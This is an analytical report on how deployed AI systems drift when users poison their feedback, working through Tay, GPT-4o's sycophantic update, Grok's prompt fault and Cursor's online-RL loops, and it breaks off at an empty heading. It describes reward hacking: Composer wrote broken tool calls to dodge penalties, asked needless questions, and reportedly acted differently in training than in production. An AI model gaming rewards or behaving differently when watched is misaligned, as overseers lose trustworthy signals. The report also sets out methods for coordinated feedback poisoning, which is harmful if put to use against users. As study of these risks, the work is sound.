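# How fast deployed AI systems drift under adversarial user populations

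## How user feedback changes a deployed system

A feedback-updated system is a deployed AI system whose later behaviour depends on what its users do. Examples include a music service that rebuilds its recommendations from each evening's plays and skips, a chatbot whose developer retrains it on thumbs-up votes, a list of trending topics, and an AI agent that writes notes during one task and reads them during the next. Operators build systems this way because user behaviour is plentiful, easy to collect, and shows something about what people want. But hostile users can use the same feedback to try to change how the system behaves.

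An adversarial user population is the set of users, possibly just one person, who try to steer a system away from its operator's aims. They do this by poisoning, which means supplying data or feedback chosen to change what the system learns. If they succeed, the result is drift, a lasting change in the system's behaviour after release, measured against the version the developer tested. The speed of drift matters because a safety test describes the system only as it was on the day of the test, and the operator has to decide how soon to test again.

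Most chatbots do not learn during a conversation. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally stop adjusting them before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI governance initiative (AIGI), gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Its running example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. If CodeBot's weights are frozen, it is the same model in month six that the evaluators tested, so their findings still hold. If the weights shift each time a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. This can happen without any attack: in one of the essay's scenarios, most users who push back on refusals turn out to have good reasons, and CodeBot gradually refuses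 less.

According to the essay, continual weight updates were still some way off for the most capable models in January 2026. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the static model as the norm, and proposes replacing it with a loop of deployment, learning and redeployment. But a deployed system can drift over a week even if its weights are frozen during every conversation, because the developer can collect feedback, train a new version and swap it in. The time between versions is the update period, and it need not be months. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has gone as low as about five hours.

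### Where the influence is stored

How long a user's influence lasts, and whom it reaches, depends on where the system keeps it.

The shortest-lived store of user feedback is the current session, the text of the conversation so far, which the model rereads before each reply. A user who corrects or persuades the model changes its next answers. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on training from user conversations, starts from the problem that such an improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the conversation. Harmful changes disappear too. A user who badgers a chatbot into abusive replies has caused an incident but not drift, because the next user gets the original model.

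Memory lasts longer than a single session. Many systems save text outside the model, such as a user's preferences, an agent's notes or a library of documents, and software pastes the relevant pieces into later sessions. The model's weights don't change, but it may read a hostile user's sentence on every later task. If several users share the memory, that sentence can reach all of them. The operator can repair this by deleting the document, as Oxford AIGI points out, but someone has to find it first.

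A program can count votes, plays, clicks and abuse reports and rank items by the totals without a language model. On X, for instance, user ratings decide whether a Community Note, a short correction written by other users, appears under a post. Everyone who views a ranked list sees the effect of this feedback. An operator who has kept the individual votes can remove the false ones and recompute the list.

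Feedback is hardest to remove from a model's weights. Training blends every contribution into the same numbers, so nobody can reliably tell afterwards which ones a particular group of votes changed. The model's safety training is stored in those same numbers, not separately, so feedback about helpfulness can gradually weaken refusals. Oxford AIGI compares repairing the weights to brain surgery. The usual alternative is rollback, in which the operator restores a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the trouble began. This also discards any improvements from later training.

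### How a recommender recomputes its lists

Real products combine these stores, and some recommenders also update their weights within an hour. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system in unusual detail. SONA picks the next track on Yandex Music, and its developers tested it on smart speakers. The service logs each play, skip, like and dislike. When a listener asks for music, the model uses that listener's history to propose and rank candidate tracks. The listener's response then becomes training data. A program groups the events into a session over at least 15 minutes, removes traffic flagged by fraud and bot filters, attaches the history as it stood when the model made its choice, and queues the result. A trainer uses the queued data to adjust the weights so that the model better predicts what people with such histories will listen to, and it sends new weights to the live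 service every ten minutes. The median time from a listener's action to a live model trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes.

SONA also responds to feedback more quickly through a live profile of each listener's last 72 hours, up to 1,000 events, which it uses when choosing tracks. A listener's plays therefore change their own stream almost at once. They affect other people's streams only through the model's weights, where one listener's effect is presumably tiny, so an attacker who wants to influence other people has to change the weights. Hostile plays could change which tracks SONA proposes well before they fully change the order, because SONA learns its ranking from the scores of a larger "teacher" model that the developers refresh only once a day.

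Updates this frequent are not unusual. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender on the same ten-minute cycle, and in *Monolith* (2022) changed parameters already went live at intervals of minutes. Part of the remaining delay is deliberate, because a system has to allow time for users to click or keep listening. *CS3* (2026) includes such a "label waiting period" as an explicit step before training.

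### How votes become a new language model

Language models usually take a longer road. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning, which means training a model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. In the recipe that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out, developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare its answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From those comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score, r. The common training rule takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with this probability:

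P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores much higher than another is almost certain to be chosen over it. The reward model is trained to give the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Then the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces more answers like those that scored well. The developer then tests and deploys the new checkpoint.

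A vote nudges a score rather than inserting a sentence into the model, and the effect carries over to similar answers, including answers to people who never voted. A thumbs-up judges one answer on its own instead of comparing it with another, but developers can turn either kind of feedback into a reward signal, a number that training is designed to increase. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's training combines several such signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour, so the influence of user votes depends on how much weight the developer gives them.

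Users' votes may often have no effect on a deployed model's weights. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, typically in weekly batches, and that whether customers' votes train future models or only compare existing ones depends on the application. Where votes are used only for comparison, adversarial voting doesn't change the weights. But a system can also train on user feedback without collecting votes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains on raw conversations, without votes or a reward model, by treating the user's next message as evidence about the answer before it.

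### Who does the steering

The simplest adversary is one person with one account, who cannot send much and whose repeated mischief stands out. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that filters that consider a user's whole record generally work better than filters that judge each message alone. A lone attacker probably does best by targeting a store where a single input can be enough to change the system's behavior, usually its memory.

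Trolls can be numerous even when they don't coordinate. One of the few counts of adversarial conversations comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations (26%) met that test. Users in those conversations gave feedback on about 3% of the bot's messages, compared with 5% in other conversations, so they cast a smaller share of the feedback votes, roughly a fifth.

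Many of those votes were not hostile. Crowdworkers judged 81% of the messages that people had liked in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 77% of the messages in those conversations that had received no vote. The likes carried little information, but they were not inverted, as they would have been if users had been trying to mis-teach the bot. This makes it hard to measure the hostile share, the fraction of all feedback that comes from the adversarial user population, and counting rude conversations will tend to overstate it.

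An attacker who controls a network of accounts can coordinate their feedback. One common filter drops feedback that disagrees with what a model has learned from other users, but Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, observes that a coordinated attack can overwhelm it because the trolls are numerous and agree with one another. Controlled accounts can also behave well most of the time. In the simulations of *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated bad raters vote falsely only against helpful notes that lean one way and otherwise rate like anyone else, which gives a filter much less evidence for detecting them.

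Fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracks the price of the text-message verification that a new account needs. Over the year to July 2025, it averaged $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one vendor and over 90% with another. Running the accounts convincingly used to be the laborious part, but *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns of thousands of AI personas that adapt to the responses they get and appear to act independently.

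Ordinary users' honest votes can make a deployed system worse. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. Nobody had coordinated the votes, but adversaries' votes would enter training the same way. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast votes can change a deployed system, but poor evidence of how few people it takes, because the pressure came from ChatGPT's general public.

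### The time from first input to repair

Drift under attack has five stages. Attackers first submit enough hostile inputs to cause a specified change in behaviour, and the number needed is called the dose. They then wait for the next update. Exposure begins when users start interacting with the changed system. The detection delay overlaps with exposure and lasts from the start of the harmful change until an alarm is triggered. The last stage is rollback, and exposure continues until it is complete.

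The first two stages determine when the changed behaviour goes live:

T = D / h + W

T is the time in hours from the first hostile input to the release of the changed version. D is the dose, h is the number of hostile inputs per hour, and W is the wait in hours between the last input needed and the release of a version that has learned from it. W depends partly on luck, because attackers who complete the dose just before a training run begins wait only for the processing, and just missing the run adds nearly a full update period. For session text W is close to zero, and for a ranking it is the time until the next recount.

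The formula assumes that hostile inputs accumulate. They may not if the system trains only on recent feedback or if honest feedback dilutes them. Suppose a change requires a certain share of inputs to be hostile, rather than a certain number. If hostile users send h inputs per hour and honest users send g, the hostile share is h / (h + g), however long the attack lasts. Attackers can't raise that share by waiting, so they need more accounts or more inputs from each account.

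The GPT-4o update shows how long the later stages can take. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, as a stopgap. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI did not disclose how many user votes had gone into the update. Records of such incidents usually include the timing but not the amount of user input, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was withdrawn within a day of its launch in 2016.

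Experiments tend to have the opposite gap, giving the dose but not the time needed to deliver it. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using only 200 labelled examples. When half of the data came from trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose from 4% to 31%. The dose was about eighty false labels, but the experiment doesn't show how many hours real users would need to submit them, or how many false labels it would take against a million honest ones. Engineering accounts such as *Sona Technical Report* give W, but for normal operation rather than an attack. Measurements on public platforms can sometimes capture dose and hours together, and mathematical results can show how the dose grows with honest traffic. For most systems, though, an estimate of T has to combine D from a laboratory with W from some company's pipeline, so it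 depends on the assumption that the two systems are alike.

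## Chatbot incidents with dated timelines

Public chatbot failures, unlike laboratory experiments, provide a record of when things happened. Three left enough evidence for a timeline in hours or days: Microsoft's Tay in March 2016, OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025, and Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, in July 2025. None of the three clearly shows users retraining a live model. Most of Tay's worst posts seem to have been text that users told it to repeat, although it is known as the chatbot that users taught to be a Nazi in less than a day. GPT-4o changed in training before the update was released, and Grok's weights did not change.

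| | Tay (2016) | GPT-4o (2025) | Grok (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | An echo command in public chat | A reward signal made from users' votes | Posts in the thread that Grok was answering |
| Who pushed | 4chan users and other trolls | Ordinary users, without coordination | Trolls and other X users, after a code change by xAI |
| Time to harm | One message, once trolls had found the command | None after release, because the new version already flattered users too much | Overnight at most |
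| Time to detection | Less than 16 hours; Microsoft gave no exact time | About three days from the start of the rollout | The morning after the code change |
| Time to repair | Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch | A stopgap on the night of detection; a full rollback by about Tuesday | xAI turned replies off about 16 hours after the change |

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated the speech of an American teenager, and Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to the company's description, which Snopes reproduced, Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

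*Tay AI*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, puts Tay's first tweet at 8:14 am. It puts the first post about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, at around 2 pm Eastern time, in a thread that drew 315 replies. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the rest of the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He dates the same thread to 11:00, which fits if his times are Pacific. For nearly six hours the forum's users tried whatever occurred to them, and Thomas found no sign that they knew how Tay worked. At about 16:50 one user discovered that Tay would repeat anything that followed the words "repeat after me". By 16:55 another user had posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that they worked.

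Know Your Meme lists the first tweet at 8:14 without a time zone, so it is unclear how long Tay was exposed to the command. If the time was Eastern, as the site's next entry suggests, trolls found the command about eleven and a half hours after launch and had roughly four hours to use it. If it was Pacific, they found it after about eight and a half hours and had roughly seven hours to use it.

Tay signed off just after midnight. Hernandez (2016) reported the same day, in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*, that the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. Over 16 hours, that is about 100 tweets a minute, far more than a person could read before they went out. The figure counts all of Tay's output, including harmless replies, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial input Tay received.

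Microsoft was already deleting Tay's racist tweets during the day, according to Know Your Meme, so some people at the company had noticed the problem well before midnight. The news seems to have spread slowly inside the company, though. Fastco.Design later reported that Lili Cheng, who directed the lab that developed Tay, woke up to discover that the chatbot had gone rogue.

### Did users teach Tay anything?

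BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gives the common explanation that users fed Tay hate speech, which Tay absorbed until it eventually produced such remarks on its own. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a scholarly paper about how people understood Tay's actions, also describes it as learning from Twitter users. Microsoft encouraged this reading at first, in a press statement that blamed the inappropriate responses on the interactions Tay was having "as it learns". But a company spokesperson then told Hernandez about a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like the misuse of a feature.

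A tweet that Tay echoes on command is a public and harmful incident, but it is not drift. Drift would require Tay to store what one user typed and reuse it with another, or to adjust its weights or other learned statistics. Evidence of drift would be a reply that Tay gave to a user who hadn't prompted it, and that it would not have given on the morning of the launch.

The blogger Davi Ottenheimer made the strongest case for dictation in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He looked through what he described as tens of thousands of tweets and found that an offensive one almost always followed a request to repeat something. Attackers then shared a screenshot of Tay's reply without the request, so Tay appeared to have made the remark unprompted. Ottenheimer gave no count, and he called the sample of conversations he published small and non-random. Still, Thomas's search supports the same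 explanation, and it is more persuasive because he began with the opposite view. He first wrote that the dictated text entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations, but he withdrew this in an update after searching for a case of such reuse and finding none.

Dictation doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive remarks. A user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist got a reply about totalitarianism that called Hitler the inventor of atheism. Another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay answered, "It was made up". Hernandez reported that some of the offensive remarks seemed to be Tay's own. But Tay may not have learned these from that day's trolls. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* traces Tay's understanding of speech to its original public data and the comedians' writing, and a system built on a large body of internet text can produce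 nonsense about Hitler on its first day. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like a program joining words it had found together elsewhere.

Know Your Meme reports that Tay began raising the trolls' favourite themes with people who had not mentioned them. Dated conversations from before and after the trolling would make this evidence of drift, but the entry gives none. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) described Tay as designed to incorporate users' text, but considered "learning" the wrong word for this. A program that copies old messages into new replies can spread abuse from one user to another without retraining, much as an agent with shared memory can.

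In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas also looked for the origin of the echo command. He pointed to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot with hand-written rules, including some for requests to repeat things. He inferred that Microsoft had reused ALICE's rules, or similar ones, and forgotten to remove the echo rule. The match is imperfect because, in the version of ALICE he tried, "repeat this" made the program echo the user but "repeat after me" produced only three dots. A leftover rule is a plausible explanation, but Microsoft did not confirm it.

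Microsoft declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for a "critical oversight" and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people but, as PCWorld noted, did not explain how the attack worked. Microsoft also did not say at the time whether Tay updated anything from conversations while it was live, how often it did so, how many accounts took part or how many of the tweets were offensive. Without those facts, the incident cannot be used to estimate the amount of adversarial input Tay received or the time between any updates.

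Tay does show fairly well how fast a crowd can find and spread an exploit. By Thomas's timeline, forum users trolled aimlessly for almost six hours before they found the command, then took five minutes to publish it. After that, anyone could produce an offensive tweet with a single message. In the formula T = D / h + W, the dose D had fallen to one message and the wait W to almost zero, but the result was an incident rather than a lasting change.

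### The accidental return

Tay came back online on 30 March and malfunctioned without being attacked. It repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" at itself and several other accounts, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers (Fortune, 2016). Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, or almost five a second, nearly three times the average rate on launch day. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* offered a likely explanation, that the message was an automatic reply to users who wrote too often and that Tay kept triggering it by sending it to itself.

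Microsoft said that it had activated Tay by mistake during testing. It took the bot offline again and made the account private. The episode is relevant to repair, though not to learning, because a withdrawn system can fail in a new way when it returns. In this case, a feature that was probably meant to limit spam seems to have generated spam.

### GPT-4o changed before anyone used it

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, nine years after Tay, was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users. Its training used feedback from people, including votes; Microsoft has not confirmed that Tay's did. The drift was complete before the update reached users, so the period from 24 to 29 April measures how long OpenAI took to notice and undo the change, not how long users took to cause it.

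The mechanism is easiest to see with numbers. OpenAI hasn't given the formula by which it combines its reward signals into one score for each answer, so suppose that it is a simple weighted sum:

R = p + w × v

An answer's total score is p + wv, where p is its score on the primary signal, v is its score on a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and w is the weight on the votes. In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal but only 0.4 on votes, because people dislike hearing that their plan is bad. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on votes. With w at 0.5, the candid answer wins by 1.00 to 0.95. With w at 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 1.13 to 1.08. The candid answer still leads by 0.3 on the primary signal, but the votes now outweigh that lead. OpenAI believes an extra signal weakened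 its primary one, and this is one way that can happen.

Testing each change separately may not help, because the effects can add up. The April update also contained changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. In the invented example, the vote signal at w = 0.5 cuts the candid answer's lead from 0.3 to 0.05. Another change that favours flattery by 0.1 would, alone, cut the lead only to 0.2. With both changes in one update, the flattering answer wins by 0.05.

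OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. None of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by a malicious user, and a model can pass them while eagerly agreeing with an unhappy but well-meaning user.

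The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people who still had the old one, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for getting good votes, so a test that counted votes was likely to show that training had worked, and unlikely to show that it had worked by making the model flatter people. The users in the test seemed to like the new model.

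A few of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each candidate model before launch, felt that this model's behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and went ahead with the rollout, a decision it later called wrong. The three days to detection therefore partly reflect how little weight the company gave to a warning it had before the rollout.

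OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the two days after the rollout, but it did not say which signal had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. The stopgap was quick because it changed only the system prompt. The full rollback ran from Monday into Tuesday because staff had to replace the weights across all of ChatGPT and wanted to avoid causing new faults, even though the earlier version was available. A user who received the update on Thursday could have had it for more than three days before the stopgap and nearly five before the old model returned.

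No adversary took part, so we can't use the incident to estimate how many votes a hostile group would need to change the model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, an average of one every ten weeks. If votes affected the model only through those updates, an attacker might have waited weeks to see any effect.

### Grok followed the thread

Grok's failure was much faster because it needed no training run. X users can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code that prepares the input for these replies. According to xAI, the change accidentally added old instructions to that input. Late on 11 July, the company published an unusually detailed explanation through Grok's account.

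The company changed parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies, and it blamed three lines. One was a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the answer, and the third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech, and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out. Users' posts had always been part of Grok's input, but the new instructions gave hostile posts more influence over its answers.

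Users took advantage of this on 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists", and Grok responded with antisemitic remarks about the surname. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how people then asked leading questions and Grok praised Hitler in reply. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without such prompting, so compliance can't be the whole explanation.

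xAI staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, seven to thirteen hours after the change if "morning" means between 6 am and noon. At 3:13 pm they turned off Grok's replies on X, citing increased abusive use. By then the faulty code had been live for 16 hours and 13 minutes, including roughly three to nine hours after staff noticed the problem. That evening xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

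xAI fixed the problem without changing the model's weights. It deleted the added instructions, removed the old code that had inserted them and restructured the surrounding system. Staff then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to check that Grok's replies had improved. The company said that the language model was not the cause and that other services running on Grok models were unaffected. If that is right, it is good evidence that retraining did not cause the behavior, since the same weights behaved differently without the extra text. Hostile users had steered individual conversations, and xAI did not need to remove anything they wrote from the model afterwards.

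xAI said the faulty code change was live for 16 hours, but the wider problem may have begun two or three days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend, before that change, xAI updated Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek. The Daily Dot reported that users later found strange replies dating back to 5 July. Those replies might have had another cause, and xAI did not list that instruction among the ones it blamed.

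xAI had also recently tried to prevent something like this. In May 2025, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review. In July the unwanted instructions arrived through code that ran before the model saw a post. A review that covers only the prompt file can miss a change of this kind. An operator has to check the complete text that reaches the model.

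### Which failures get noticed

Conditions for detecting all three incidents were close to ideal. Tay and Grok posted in public, where anyone could take a screenshot, and people could recognize the offensive replies without expert help. ChatGPT's conversations are private, but the update reached a very large number of people at once and changed the tone of ordinary answers.

A slower or narrower change would be much more likely to escape notice. Suppose hostile votes make a chatbot slightly more likely to recommend one company's product, or weaken its refusals only in a language that few of the developer's staff can read. Each answer might look reasonable, and a user who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with. The developer would need to test both the old and new versions for that behaviour.

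OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before April 2025, but the company had no deployment test for it. Its release process could easily have passed earlier GPT-4o updates that each made the model a little more flattering. There is no evidence that this happened, but the absence of an earlier scandal is only weak evidence that it didn't.

A failure enters the public record only after someone detects it, so recorded detection times are biased toward short delays. If users exposed three of ten harmful changes within a week and nobody ever found the other seven, a list of known incidents would suggest that detection takes a few days, even though most of the changes were never detected. The delays of hours for Grok and days for GPT-4o are therefore better read as detection times for obvious failures. An operator who planned for all failures to surface that quickly would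 be too optimistic.

The record can also make chatbots look more fragile than they are. Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like Tay's first day, according to BuzzFeed News. Uneventful deployments like those rarely get an hour-by-hour history, so three failures can't show how often hostile users succeed. The detailed accounts also come from people with something at stake. OpenAI and xAI wrote the timelines of their own mistakes, and trolls chose many of the Tay screenshots that newspapers printed. By 31 March 2016 Tay's tweets were no longer publicly visible, so outsiders could not count them.

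Thomas's blog describes a small case that resembles what people believed about Tay. A developer using the name "bitshepard" wrote on Hacker News that his chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He traced the change in the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and after a few months it was much less racist but still produced an occasional slur. If his account is accurate, one person caused lasting drift within about two days, and later conversations only partly reversed it. He gave no message counts and published no logs, and the case is known only from his comment.

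## Models retrained on live user feedback

Some commercial language models learn from their users within hours, and the best documented of these write code. Cursor has published two short accounts of its training loops, and Meta has described slower loops for its chatbots. These are companies' descriptions of their own products, not controlled studies. They are useful evidence of how often a model changes, but none describes an organised attack on the training.

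### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and the user accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Programmers supply feedback as they work, because they either accept or reject every suggestion they see.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model's choices are partly random, a program gives each choice a reward, and training makes the choices with higher rewards more likely. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues use as an illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

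0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore gives a higher average reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion that users accept 40% of the time and -0.15 for one they accept 10% of the time. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

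The method needs data from the version being trained, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint and watch how users respond before the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Cursor receives 25 to 33 million requests.

The simplified reward also gives a rough idea of what hostile users could do. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, so Tab should show it. If more than a sixth of the feedback on it comes from accounts that reject everything, acceptance falls below 25% and Tab gets a higher expected reward by showing nothing. If the same share came from accounts that accept everything, Tab would show a suggestion that honest users accept only 10% of the time. Popular suggestions are harder to suppress, since attackers would need to supply over two-thirds of the feedback on one that honest users accept 80% of the time.

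The relevant figure is the attackers' share of feedback on that kind of code, not on all code. Supplying a sixth of 25 million requests would be very difficult, but a rarely used software library might appear in only a few hundred suggestions per round. But a few hundred examples in such a large batch may hardly change the weights in one update, so attackers would probably have to continue for many rounds.

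### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version of Composer as often as every five hours.

The cycle begins when the user's copy of Cursor records how people respond to Composer's work, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) from interactions with the current checkpoint and convert the responses into reward signals. A training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, using its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests. If the results are good, the company deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting data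 from it.

Because the reward is noisy, training needs large batches, which offer some protection against a small group of attackers. Attackers also can't save up hostile feedback for weeks, because each batch comes from the latest checkpoint or one very close to it. But each batch's effect stays in the weights, so a slight shift repeated four or five times a day could add up unless honest feedback counteracted it.

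The test gate should catch a checkpoint that has become worse at programming in general, but it is less likely to catch one that has begun to favour a particular company's library if its code still works. Simulated tests have another weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently during training than in production.

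Cursor also ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error. The edit and follow-up figures also measure the kind of user response that the training rewards, a weakness shared by OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

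### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Twice, Composer's training found a way to raise the reward without doing better work. Neither case involved hostile users.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Composer then learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the problem.

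In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the code it changed, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Such questions are sometimes useful, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask them never reversed. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

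In both cases, a neutral outcome had a higher expected reward than a probable penalty. Tab's zero reward for making no suggestion works the same way, except that Cursor wanted the model to hold back.

### When the user wants the bug

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real programmers need working code, so each attempted exploit effectively becomes a bug report.

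Cursor's own examples only partly support this. The company had been discarding examples in which a broken tool call left a user dissatisfied, so that dissatisfaction couldn't correct the model. Cursor also had to monitor a measurement outside the reward to notice the fall in editing, because the reward was still encouraging it.

Hostile users are a more serious problem for the argument, which holds only if the reward captures what users want. A network of accounts could keep every edit that adds a certain software package and complain about edits that use its competitors. The reward would then rise as Composer used the package more often. Honest programmers might never complain, because their code would still run. Training Composer to write code that fails would be harder, because those programmers would soon object. Neither of Cursor's posts describes how the company screens accounts or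 limits one user's influence, so outsiders can't estimate how many accounts such an attack would take.

Training on hostile users' input can make a model more resistant to attack if those users don't control the reward. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that updates a small add-on to a model's weights during use. An attacking model tried to make the prototype break the rules in its system prompt, and changed tactics as the prototype improved. A separate verifier judged whether each answer followed the rules. Under attack, the original model followed them in 27% of cases. After training on 100 scenarios, the best version followed them in 75%, and during training it averaged 61% on scenarios it had not yet seen. The attacker chose the questions but had no influence on the reward, whereas in Cursor's loop the same user supplies both.

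### BlenderBot 3 and its troll filter

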